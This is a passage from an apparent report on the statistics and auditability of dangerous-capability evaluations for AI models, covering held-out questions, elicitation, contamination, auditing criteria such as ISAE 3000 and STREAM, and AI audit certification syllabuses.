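The tuned model answered 36 of the 50 held-out questions correctly, a score of 72%. With the simple formula for independent questions, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84%, or 12.4 points either way. The original score of 62%, on all 200 questions, had a margin of 6.7 points. The developer therefore has to choose between a better setup and a more precise score.

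Moving questions from the tuning set to the held-out set narrows the interval but makes it harder to find a good prompt. The last column of the table gives the typical chance error in the measured difference between two prompts, assuming that exactly one of them gets the right answer on 10% of the questions.

| Held-out questions | Tuning questions | Margin around a score of 72% | Chance error when comparing two prompts |
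|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | ±12.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 150 | 50 | ±7.2 points | 4.5 points |

A larger benchmark would ease the conflict. For a score p and a margin d, the number of held-out questions needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A developer needs about 323 held-out questions to measure a score near the 70% threshold with a margin of error of 5 points. If it holds out a quarter of its questions, it needs roughly 1,290 in all. If answers within each group of 10 questions correlate at 0.2, it needs about 900 held-out questions and 3,600 in total.

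Experts would have to write those questions, and running agents on them is also expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at agent tasks, or $1.84 each. At that price, trying 20 setups on about 970 tuning tasks would cost nearly $36,000 for one model.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests holding out 20–30% of questions. On a 200-question test, that is 40 to 60 questions, which gives a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points near the threshold. The Network also tells evaluators to balance statistical power against cost, but does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

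The developer could use all 200 questions for testing by rotating them. It would divide the 20 groups into four sets, tune on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until every set had served as the test. The margin would then fall to about 6 points. But the developer would have to tune four times, and the score would measure its tuning method rather than one final prompt. Rotation also requires software or separate teams to do the tuning, because a person who studied a question in one round cannot forget it in the next.

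### The same prompt or the best prompt for each model

The choice of prompt can determine the size of the gap between models, so giving every model the same prompt may be less fair than it looks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B beat Falcon-7B by 9.9 points when the prompt had the model complete the question, and by 46.5 points when the prompt listed the options by letter. When each model was given the better of the two prompts for it, the gap was 32.2 points.

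All three figures are correct. A company whose software lists options by letter should use the 46.5-point figure, while someone who wants to know which model can answer more science questions should use the 32.2-point figure.

To resolve this conflict, the Network says evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way, but should decide how far to standardise the prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. AISI likewise chooses whether to test a model at its best or as people are expected to use it based on the evaluation's objective.

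Identical settings can also favour one model. AISI points out that an equal computing budget can make a comparison unfair, because it tends to hold back newer agents most. Equal effort, such as 20 prompts per model, is a reasonable compromise, but it still favours whichever model the evaluator already knows how to prompt.

The developer in the example evaluation has no rival model to compare, but using the best prompt may still make for an unfair comparison, because the 70% threshold may itself come from an older model's score. Suppose that model scored 70% with a plain prompt and gave novices real help in a trial, so the developer set the threshold at 70%. Tuning the prompt might have raised the older model's score to 80%, so a score of 72% from the new model with a tuned prompt would be weaker evidence of danger than it looks. The developer should tune the older model's prompt with the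 same effort before relying on the threshold.

### Private questions or outside scrutiny

Keeping questions private protects them from contamination, but it stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Reviewers could correct the answer keys of the physics benchmarks because they could read the questions. Suppose 10 of the 200 biology answers in the key are wrong and the developer publishes a random sample of 20 questions. The sample has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the questions with wrong answers.

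*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) puts more weight on scrutiny. It argues that the conference should open safety claims to examination in advance, so that critics have fewer to correct later. Evaluators can't fully do this for a benchmark of dangerous biology questions, because publishing the questions and answers could help someone cause harm.

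In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators share information by default and withhold it selectively. Evaluators should always disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous material, methods of attacking a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data.

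How much evaluators withhold depends partly on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, while governments and other trusted bodies may see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators that keep a dataset hidden explain how they created and validated the questions, and can add invented examples.

For the biology benchmark, the developer could publish the topics, the marking method and a description of how experts checked the answer key, and show the questions only to the auditor. The developer could still train on its own questions. ISED therefore considers impartial outsiders well suited to keeping private test sets, as NIST does in its AITE programme.

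The Canadian institute treats how many test questions to withhold as an open question. It thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. It also suggests comparing scores on the published and withheld questions, since a gap could reveal contamination.

That check needs a large benchmark. If the developer published a random 100 of its 200 questions and withheld the rest, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of 6.9 points. Only a gap of more than about 13 points would be statistically significant, so a leak that raised the public score by 10 points would usually go unnoticed.

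### Automatic scoring or realistic tasks

Automatic scoring makes it practical to ask many questions and mark them all in the same way. But the Network warns that automation can push evaluators to test abilities that are easy for a machine to score rather than the ability they care about. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, calls for tests that represent a system's purpose and reflect how real users interact with it. For example, a novice whose experiment has failed will describe the problem badly and ask follow-up questions, and a multiple-choice test includes neither.

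Suppose the developer replaces its 200 questions with 30 realistic conversations about failed experiments, and experts grade each one by hand. The new test is probably more valid, but the margin of error for a score near 70% is 16 points, even if the experts make no mistakes.

If the tasks allow it, software can grade every answer and experts can regrade a random sample to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, develop methods for dividing a budget between a cheap but often inaccurate grader and a better, more expensive one. A simpler calculation shows why the combination can help. When software and experts pass about the same share of answers, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

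V/N + D × (1/n − 1/N)

where N is the number of answers, n is the number that experts regrade, V is the variance between answers, and D is the variance of the difference between the two sets of grades. Suppose V is 0.236, as for a score of 62%, and the software disagrees with experts on 10% of answers, so that D is 0.10. If experts regrade 100 of 200 answers, the standard error is 4.1 points. Using only the experts' 100 grades would give 4.9 points, and having them grade all 200 would give 3.4.

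This method corrects the grading but not the choice of questions. Experts could regrade all 200 multiple-choice answers and still not learn whether the model can rescue a failed experiment. The Network therefore asks evaluators to treat automation as a design choice and to decide whether it distorts what they want to measure.

### Starting from the decision

When principles conflict, the Network usually says the choice depends on the objective. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) gives more specific advice to evaluators with limited resources, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA advises them to first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests, go deeper if they see a signal,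 and state the limits of what they did. The security company Irregular gives similar advice in its *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, using the example of a laboratory deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

Suppose the developer in the example evaluation will release its model without extra safeguards only if the interval for the tuned score lies entirely below 70%. With 50 held-out questions, the model can answer at most 28 correctly (56%) to meet that condition. It answered 36, so the developer must either add safeguards or test further. The untuned score of 62% is more precise, but it is little use for this decision because determined users will try other prompts if the first one fails.

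A company choosing a model to answer its laboratory staff's routine questions would have different priorities. It could give every candidate the prompt its staff will use, and spend its money on more test questions rather than tuning.

INESIA's advice to begin with light tests needs care when the claim is about safety. A quick test may find nothing only because the testers did too little to elicit the behavior they were looking for.

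The principle of starting from the decision also works less well when several people rely on the same score. A developer might reasonably use a standard prompt to compare its new model with last year's, but an insurer might then read the result as evidence of safety. Reporting both the standard and the tuned score would serve both readers. Other conflicts have no such solution. For example, a developer cannot both publish a question and keep it private.

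### Whether anyone can check a recorded reason

Because these choices take judgement, guidance often calls for evaluators to write down their reasons, as the Network does for each change made during tuning. This record helps an auditor only if some of the reasons could be shown to be false or inadequate.

Suppose the developer writes that it held out 50 questions because official guidance recommends 20–30%. The auditor can confirm that 50 is 25% of 200, but that reason does not justify a margin of 12 points. In a better record, the developer would commit before the final run to adding safeguards or testing further if the model answers more than 28 of the 50 questions correctly. The auditor can then recalculate the threshold of 28, compare the record's date with the logs, and check what the developer did after the model answered 36 correctly.

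No record can prove that a developer's stated reason for a choice was the real one. A developer might prefer a small held-out set because it produces a wide interval, which will rarely show that the model is above the threshold. But the motive matters less if the developer has already committed to responding cautiously to unclear results.

Reasons for secrecy are harder to check, because the evidence for them is often secret too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a committee that would approve each decision to withhold material. Its members would sign a form with five parts:

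- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk
- the level of disclosure chosen
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

A missing part would be grounds for refusing the restriction. A public log would name the committee members and list the kinds of material withheld. Outsiders could appeal to a second committee with at least half new members.

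An auditor could easily check whether the form is complete, whether the review date has passed and whether an outside reviewer signed it. Judging whether the feared harm is plausible takes expertise and usually access to the material. The researcher who leads the study also sits on the first committee, so its approval is not fully independent. Navaie presents the procedure as a way to document these decisions and open them to challenge, not as a solution to every conflict between transparency and safety.

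Someone also has to do the checking. In a small pilot, Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. One person coded all ten, and the 95% interval for the true share of papers citing such a check reaches 27.8%. Still, researchers who rarely have their main results checked are unlikely to find volunteers to check smaller decisions, such as their reasons for holding out 50 questions.

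## Whether the principles are specific enough to audit against

An auditor can look up a record such as "we held out 50 questions", but also needs a criterion for judging whether 50 was enough. The assurance standard that best fits the example evaluation is ISAE 3000, IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. It requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The principles of evaluation method don't meet these requirements when they are stated only as general questions. More specific versions can meet them when they concern what an evaluator reported and did, but it is much harder to write a criterion for whether the evaluator did enough.

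### What ISAE 3000 requires of a criterion

**Relevant** criteria produce information that helps the intended users make a decision. For an insurer deciding whether to cover the developer in the example evaluation, a rule about whether better prompts could lift the score above 70% would be far more useful than one about the layout of score tables.

Criteria are **complete** when they include everything that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. A set that covered leaked questions and margins of error but not elicitation would be incomplete, because the model scored 72% on held-out questions after the developer tuned its setup.

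**Reliable** criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent judgements about the same kind of thing in similar circumstances. The judgements don't have to be identical, but they shouldn't differ merely because the developer hired a different firm. This is the hardest requirement for AI evaluation to meet.

**Neutral** criteria are free from bias. The rule "Remove any question found online" favours a developer that wants a low score, even though it sounds neutral. Applying it to the held-out questions lowered the tuned score from 72% to 67.5%, whether or not the leak had helped the model.

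**Understandable** criteria make sense to the people who will use the audit report. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, adds that the criteria should not be open to significantly different interpretations.

ISAE 3000 also rules out vague descriptions of expectations. To spot them in a law or regulation, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under the rule. By this test, the rule "the evaluator must consider uncertainty" is too vague. One developer treats the 200 biology questions as independent and reports an interval of 55.3% to 68.7%, entirely below the danger threshold. Another allows for the 20 groups of related questions and reports 50.7% to 73.3%, which includes the threshold. Both considered uncertainty, so both reports comply with the rule.

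ICAEW's remedy for a vague rule is a "basis of preparation", in which management explains how it applied the rule and why. The auditor then judges the company's report against both the rule and the explanation. The developer could state, for example, that it would estimate the model's performance on similar biology questions and allow for the groups. That would give the auditor something definite to check, but the developer would be setting some of the criteria for its own audit.

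The IAASB partly guards against this. Auditors may presume that criteria set by law, or by a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, are suitable if they are relevant and nothing suggests otherwise. Auditors may not presume this about criteria written for a single audit, which are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report. The IAASB also prefers that the intended users help choose the criteria, or at least confirm that the criteria suit their purposes.

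Users must be able to see the criteria too. If biosecurity experts keep their list of dangerous laboratory tasks secret, an auditor can use it only in a report for people who have access to the list.

These requirements also apply to less thorough audits. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. The same reasoning applies to the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which range from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A higher level gives the auditor more evidence but does not clarify what "consider uncertainty" requires.

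### Three checks for each principle

For each principle, an auditor can check whether the evaluator disclosed what it did, whether it followed the procedure it described, and whether that procedure was adequate for the claim. The table applies these three checks to the biology benchmark.

| | Disclosed? | Followed? | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the report list the laboratory tasks that the score covers? | Did experts match the questions to those tasks as described? | Do the questions cover the tasks that matter to the claim? |
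| Elicitation | Does the report give the prompts, tools, budget and safeguards? | Do the logs match that setup and the stated number of trials? | Is more effort unlikely to change the conclusion? |
| Contamination | Does the report say which checks the developer made and which it skipped? | Does repeating the search find the same leaked questions? | Is the conclusion safe from any plausible effect of leaks? |
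| Uncertainty | Does the report give an interval and say what it estimates? | Does recalculation from the individual grades give the same interval? | Does the method allow for the groups of related questions? |

A developer that truthfully reports trying only one prompt, for example, would pass the first two checks for elicitation and fail the third.

The published report is enough for the disclosure check. The other two need records that outsiders rarely see.

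| | To check that the developer followed its procedure | To judge whether the procedure was adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Task list; each expert's separate matching of questions to tasks; marking scheme | Wrong answers, with refusals marked; results from human comparisons or uplift studies |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; full logs; dated list of every setup tried and dropped | Scores with larger budgets; another team's attempt to improve the result |
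| Contamination | Item histories; training cutoff date; search terms and dates | Results on parallel items; logs of any web access |
| Uncertainty | Grade for every question and run; group labels; analysis code; dated plan | Other models' results on the same questions; a sample regraded by experts |

An item history records who wrote a question, what source it came from, who has had access to it, and where it has been published. The developer needs to start this record when writing the question, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it years later.

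Existing rules secure only some of these records. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced AI models, requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose the biology model refused to answer 24 of the 200 questions. Five random samples would have about a 52% chance of containing no refusals, so a reader could easily miss the problem. The AI Office may ask for more samples, but it would first need a reason to do so.

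According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code also requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market, but an auditor would still need the original logs.

The IAASB suggests that auditors agree on access with the developer before they start. The developer would hand over all relevant records and anything else the auditor requests, and let the auditor speak to any of its staff. The IAASB also says that a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance, so the auditor could not make that change because logs turned out to be missing.

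### Where two auditors could disagree

Two competent auditors of the example evaluation should rarely disagree about disclosure, since the report either includes an interval or does not. With complete records, they should also agree about whether the developer followed its procedure, because both can recalculate the score and compare the logs with the report. Most of their disagreements will be about adequacy.

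Elicitation is an obvious case, because the developer's claim concerns help for a novice. One auditor might accept a single plain prompt, reasoning that a novice would probably write one. Another might object that a novice can copy an expert's prompt from the internet. The EU Code tells developers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, but both auditors could believe they were applying that rule.

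A precise description of the misuser would bring the two auditors closer to agreement. In a sample report, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. If the developer adopted that description and added that the group can use any public prompt or tool, neither auditor could accept a test that used only one plain prompt.

When estimating uncertainty, both auditors might account for the groups of related questions but assume different correlations within them, so that only one auditor's interval stays below the threshold. A better criterion would require the developer to state the correlation at which its conclusion would change, about 0.05 here, and to give evidence that the actual correlation is lower. The auditors could still disagree about that evidence, but a developer with no evidence would fail either audit.

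When judging construct validity, one auditor might accept the overall score of 62%, while the other insists on the 73% that the model scored on questions about practical laboratory work. They would disagree less if the developer had to state before the run which score its claim depended on, and then report both.

Some disagreements between auditors don't affect the conclusion. They could differ about how much the 40 questions found online raised the score of 62%, but they would still agree that the leaks do not undermine the claim. Auditors already treat small errors in company accounts this way, judging them by whether they could change the decision of someone using the accounts. An answer-key error that shifts the score by one point is probably immaterial at 62% but could change the conclusion at 69.5%.

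The direct way to find out whether a criterion is reliable is to have several auditors judge the same files separately. Simple agreement rates can flatter a criterion, however. Suppose two auditors each examine 100 evaluations, each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 86. If each had passed 90% at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

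κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An agreement rate of 86% would therefore be poor evidence that the criterion works.

### How much detail existing documents give

Appendix 3 of the EU Code covers the evaluations in a developer's full risk assessment. Some of it is easy to audit. For example, it gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and an auditor can check this against the dates of each evaluation. It also lists a relevant PhD or three years of relevant work among the qualifications that an evaluation team might have, and an auditor can check these against the team's CVs.

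The central requirements are harder to check. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and elicitation must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It says internally valid results are as accurate as scientifically possible, but gives only examples of how to demonstrate this, such as using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training and repeating the test under different conditions. Two auditors could agree that the developer had repeated its test and still disagree about whether the result was valid.

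A "state-of-the-art" requirement doesn't go out of date. As elicitation improves, developers have to do more without anyone rewriting the Code. But the auditor has to know what the state of the art was on the day of the test, and experts may not agree on that.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation rules in Appendix 3 with what eight AI companies have disclosed. For example, it notes the use of flexible token limits in hacking tests. Comparisons like this can show what a company reported, but showing that the limits were state of the art would take much more evidence.

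STREAM, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology benchmarks, is much more specific. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and otherwise nothing. The criterion on uncertainty, for example, requires at least an appropriate measure, such as a confidence interval with its level. Full credit also requires the number of runs and a clear presentation of the figures.

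The developer in the example evaluation could probably earn that full point by reporting "62%, 95% interval 55.3% to 68.7%, one run". Because STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, it normally leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator, and an interval that ignores the groups need not lower the score. More surprisingly, none of the 28 questions in STREAM's summary checklist covers contamination, so a report could score well without saying whether anyone had looked for leaked questions.

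McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM reliable in the auditor's sense, meaning that independent reviewers would usually reach similar conclusions. They replaced broad questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with narrower ones, such as whether it describes the question writers' experience in the field. Five people used a near-final version to score two model reports, and the team then clarified the wording. In describing this trial, they do not report how often the five agreed.

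Reed and colleagues provide a little more evidence. For most of the benchmarks they examined, two analysts separately applied every criterion, and then all three members of the team met to settle differences. They usually reached consensus but voted in a few cases. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable and thought reasonable observers could disagree with some of their assessments. They did not publish an agreement rate either. All three had helped write STREAM, so people new to it would probably agree less often.

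A detailed rubric can reveal differences that a single verdict on whether a report is "transparent" would hide. OpenAI's report on o3, for example, at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) leaves particular methods to an appendix. The main text would help organisations define their objectives, derive requirements from them and choose suitable methods. An auditor could use it to ask whether the developer had a clear objective and picked a test to match, but not to decide whether a test with 200 questions was large enough.

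NIST also warns that organisations cannot define some requirements precisely enough to test, and cannot evaluate some characteristics as rigorously as a high-assurance audit would need. For example, if nobody can write a reliable criterion for "cannot help with dangerous laboratory work", the auditor should decline to give an opinion on that claim and offer to examine a narrower one.

### The dispute over detailed rules

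Brown argues that procedures for assurance exist but technical criteria are missing, and bases this mainly on the Digital Services Act audits. The European Commission required these audits to provide reasonable assurance, which is the stronger kind. But auditors had to derive criteria for the algorithms' behaviour from the law itself, and each firm added its own rules about what was sufficient.

Readers therefore can't easily tell whether conclusions differ because the platforms differ or because the rules do. Brown thinks the assurance framework held up well. The account would be more convincing if it included two firms auditing the same algorithm and reaching the same conclusion, since suitable criteria are supposed to make auditors consistent with one another.

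Brown also accepts that ISAE 3000 needs some interpretation for AI. Auditors developed its concepts for subjects that mostly stay the same between inspections, whereas an AI system's output can vary from run to run. Auditors need guidance on how many outputs make a sufficient sample and when a variation is material. Evaluation methods can supply part of this guidance. For example, a power calculation shows how many questions give an 80% chance of a clear result, but the auditor still has to decide whether 80% is good enough.

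A common objection to detailed criteria is that they reward box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues made avoiding "superficial compliance" the first of their four design goals. They also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. Software in the cars recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The detailed test procedure did not prevent the deception and may have made the test easier to recognise.

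Vague criteria do not prevent box-ticking. A developer can satisfy "considered uncertainty" with a single sentence, whereas "report the correlation at which the conclusion would change" at least requires a calculation. The greater danger is criteria that cover only disclosure, because developers could then improve their reports without improving their tests. STREAM carries this risk if readers mistake a high score for evidence that a model is safe, which its creators warn against.

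NIST's worry that detailed rules will soon be out of date is harder to dismiss, because AISI has raised its token limit for hacking tests twentyfold. That is a reason to keep token limits out of rules that are hard to change, but such rules could still require evaluators to show that a higher limit would be unlikely to change their conclusion.

### Keeping the details in annexes

One way to reconcile the two sides is to keep the principles in a stable main text and put the details in annexes that experts can revise separately. For uncertainty, the main text and annexes might look like this.

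| Layer | Example | How often it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | How much would the score change if the evaluator repeated the test with differences that don't matter to the claim? | Rarely |
| Criterion | The report names the quantity it estimates, allows for related questions, and says whether the conclusion holds across the interval | Every few years |
| Annex | Accepted methods for tests with few groups; confidence level; minimum number of runs | Whenever methods improve |

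The auditor would apply the criteria and the annex, and use the principle when they did not fit the case. Suppose the annex accepts a method, and researchers later show that its intervals are far too narrow. An evaluator who used the method would have followed the annex, but the auditor should still report that the conclusion may be wrong. ISAE 3000 already has a similar safeguard, under which criteria written for a single audit are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report.

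Parts of this structure exist. NIST's outline separates the framework from the methods in its appendix. The experts who led drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter asked the European Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue compliance guidance between reviews.

The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is widely recognised, but the accountancy body ICAEW does not regard it as suitable criteria on its own. ICAEW says organisations should first turn the standard into control objectives specific to them. An AI evaluation standard would probably need similar detail for each kind of claim, since a test of biological knowledge and a test of a coding agent need different records.

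However, if a small group of specialists updated an annex every few months, each auditor might have to check afresh that it was suitable. The IAASB lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable when a recognised body has issued them through a transparent process, which takes time, and an annex updated so often might lose that presumption. A slower committee's rules would have more authority but would be out of date more often. A reasonable compromise would be to revise the criteria on a fixed schedule and use a faster process for settings such as token limits, with public comment on both.

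Developers and auditors also have to agree on which version of the annex applies. The simplest rule is to use the one in force when the developer finalized its plan, so that the developer cannot choose the more convenient version after seeing the results. The auditor would separately report any later change to the annex that affects the conclusion.

The EU Code shows how easily versions can diverge. The July 2025 PDF and the Future of Life Institute's online copy both allow a developer to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks. The online copy requires benchmarks that measure both general abilities and those specific to the risk, while the PDF requires only "relevant" ones. A developer that had tested only general abilities would clearly fail under the online copy but could argue that it passed under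 the PDF.

### What lawmakers have asked for

The Digital Services Act required audits before technical criteria for them existed, whereas Virginia has started by asking whether such criteria exist. In April 2026 it enacted a law, described by Brown, that orders a study of whether the state could set up a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would assess AI models and applications. A state technology commission had until 1 November 2026 to report. Brown says several other states are discussing similar proposals.

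The law requires the commission to consider whether identifiable and measurable metrics for risk are available, which standards exist for reducing risk, how people currently evaluate whether risk-reduction measures work, and what other states do. As Brown describes it, the law does not specify ISAE 3000 or any other standard for the assessments. Brown thinks the commission should start from ISAE 3000 because it already covers who may verify a claim, what evidence they need and how they report.

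That would settle the procedure but not the question about metrics. For the biology benchmark, a verifier can measure the number of questions, the width of the interval and the number of setups tried, but not how much danger a score of 70% represents, at least until someone compares scores with the practical help that models give. If a state required verification before then, each verifier would have to choose its own threshold or accept the developer's.

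## Whether the principles can be taught and examined

If a state like Virginia required outside verification, it would need criteria for judging evaluations and people who can apply them. A profession normally sets out an agreed body of knowledge that its members must learn, be examined on and apply. Examiners could already write fair questions about much of evaluation methodology, but the best-known AI audit and governance certificates cover very little of it.

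### How a body of knowledge becomes an exam

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* sets out most of the steps. PECB certifies professionals, including lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A panel analysed the tasks in the job, considered survey results and divided the necessary skills into seven domains. For each domain, PECB lists what a candidate must know and be able to do.

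PECB then divided the exam's 80 multiple-choice questions among the domains. Conducting an audit gets 19 questions, for example, and closing one gets seven. The pass mark is 70%, or 56 correct answers, so a candidate could get all 19 questions on conducting an audit wrong and still pass with 61. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, also passes candidates on their total score alone. An exam that gave a tenth of its marks to evaluation method would therefore need a separate minimum score for that part.

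Chance affects the result too. If the 80 questions are a random sample of those PECB might have asked, a candidate who knows the answers to 65% of all possible questions has about a one-in-five chance of passing.

Examiners also have to try out new questions and replace old ones. ISACA includes unscored trial questions in its exams. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) typically updates 10–15% of each version of its AI governance exam every year, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. At that rate, updating every question once would take seven to ten years. That is probably fast enough for a question about why evaluators hold items out, but too slow for one about current token limits.

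People's knowledge also goes out of date. According to O*NET OnLine's *Certification* entry, holders of ISACA's AI audit certificate renew it every three years through continuing education, without another exam.

### What the current syllabuses contain

The IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate is for people who govern AI, not specifically for auditors. The outline in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) has been in force since February 2026 and has 13 topics, mostly about law, policy and the oversight of AI projects. The topic closest to evaluation method is the governance of training and testing data. The exam consists of 100 multiple-choice questions.

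ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for people who already hold an audit or accounting qualification. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33% of the exam to governance and risk, 46% to AI operations and 21% to audit tools and techniques. Two of the 17 headings, "testing techniques for AI solutions" and "audit testing and sampling methodologies", mention testing. If headings within each domain had equal weight, these two would account for about ten of the 90 questions. Some would probably be about how auditors sample a company's records rather than how evaluators test a model. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam supports, such as evaluating suppliers, privacy programmes and the monitoring of metrics, but none mentions judging a test score.

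The 12 sample questions in ISACA's *Free AAIA Practice Quiz* give a similar impression. Two concern A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system. Both ask what to vary between the versions, and neither asks how many cases are needed to tell a real difference from chance. Yet according to research ISACA cites, auditors of AI systems need to know data science, statistics and mathematics. The exam is taken without calculators or notepaper, which limits how much statistics it can test.

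BABL AI, the audit firm that Brown writes for, comes closest. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses of about a week each, one of them on the statistics of testing. Students learn about standard errors, significance tests and several kinds of validity. They also learn to check coverage by comparing the inputs a test includes with those the system will receive in use.

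| | IAPP (AIGP) | ISACA (AAIA) | BABL AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Not named | Not named | Kinds of validity; test coverage |
| Elicitation | Not named | Not named | Not named; closest topic is adversarial testing |
| Contamination | Not named; covers governance of test data | Not named; covers data management | Keep test data out of development; leaked benchmarks not named |
| Uncertainty | Not named | Not named; covers audit sampling | Standard errors and significance tests |

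"Not named" means that the published outlines don't name the topic. A course or an exam question could still cover it, but candidates and employers would have no reason to expect that.

Even BABL AI's sample exam could include more about uncertainty. In one question, a hiring algorithm selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and the exam candidate calculates the ratio of the two rates, 0.75. With 100 applicants of each sex, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference would run from about −3 to 23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The question would test evaluation method as well as arithmetic if it gave the number of applicants and required candidates to judge whether chance could explain the gap.

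The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) also has a body of knowledge, according to A-LIGN, an audit and compliance firm whose vice-president leads the working group that wrote it. The IAAA does not appear to have published it. In May 2026 Brown reported that the association was still developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training.

### What the profession says is missing

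That working group met in Seville in June 2025 with other specialists in auditing, law, engineering and regulation. The participants then signed A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), which names five gaps in current practice:

- consistent terms and definitions
- clear boundaries for what an audit covers
- professional standards
- agreement on the qualifications an auditor needs
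- agreed methods, metrics, benchmarks and audit procedures

The lack of agreed methods is the most serious gap for an examiner, who can't fairly mark an answer wrong if experts would defend it. An exam is still possible if it keeps to what experts agree on. For example, specialists disagree about the best interval for a small benchmark with few groups, but they agree that ignoring the groups can make an interval too narrow. An examiner can set questions about the effect of ignoring groups and leave out the choice of interval until there is better evidence.

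The signatories promised to define core competencies and to develop and test "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses. Many of them would benefit from a recognised profession, so their claim that AI safety efforts will fail without one warrants caution. Their list of gaps is more credible because in it they admit shortcomings in their own field.

The UK government has taken on part of this work. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession in AI assurance, a term that includes audits. The consortium started in June 2026 under BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, and its members include the national standards, accreditation and measurement bodies. In its first year it is due to produce a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics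 with a registration process, and a statement of the information that assurance work requires.

The consortium does not appear to have published the skills framework yet, though its first year runs until mid-2027. In September 2026 the deputy president of BCS was still saying that the AI industry needed to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The government intends the framework to inform any future certification or registration scheme, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, so it could have a wide influence. If the framework left out elicitation, for example, later courses and exams might too.

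### Three sample tasks

An examiner could base questions on the example evaluation. This one tests recall and is worth 2 marks.

> A developer tries 20 prompts on 150 questions and picks the best. It then reports that prompt's score on 50 other questions, which it did not look at while choosing. What are the 50 questions called, and why should the reported score come from them?

The candidate gets one mark for "held-out items" or an equivalent term. The other mark is for explaining that the best score on the 150 questions is probably too high, because of luck or because the prompt suits those particular questions. An answer of "It is more accurate" gets no marks without a reason.

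The next task is a calculation worth 4 marks. Candidates may use a calculator.

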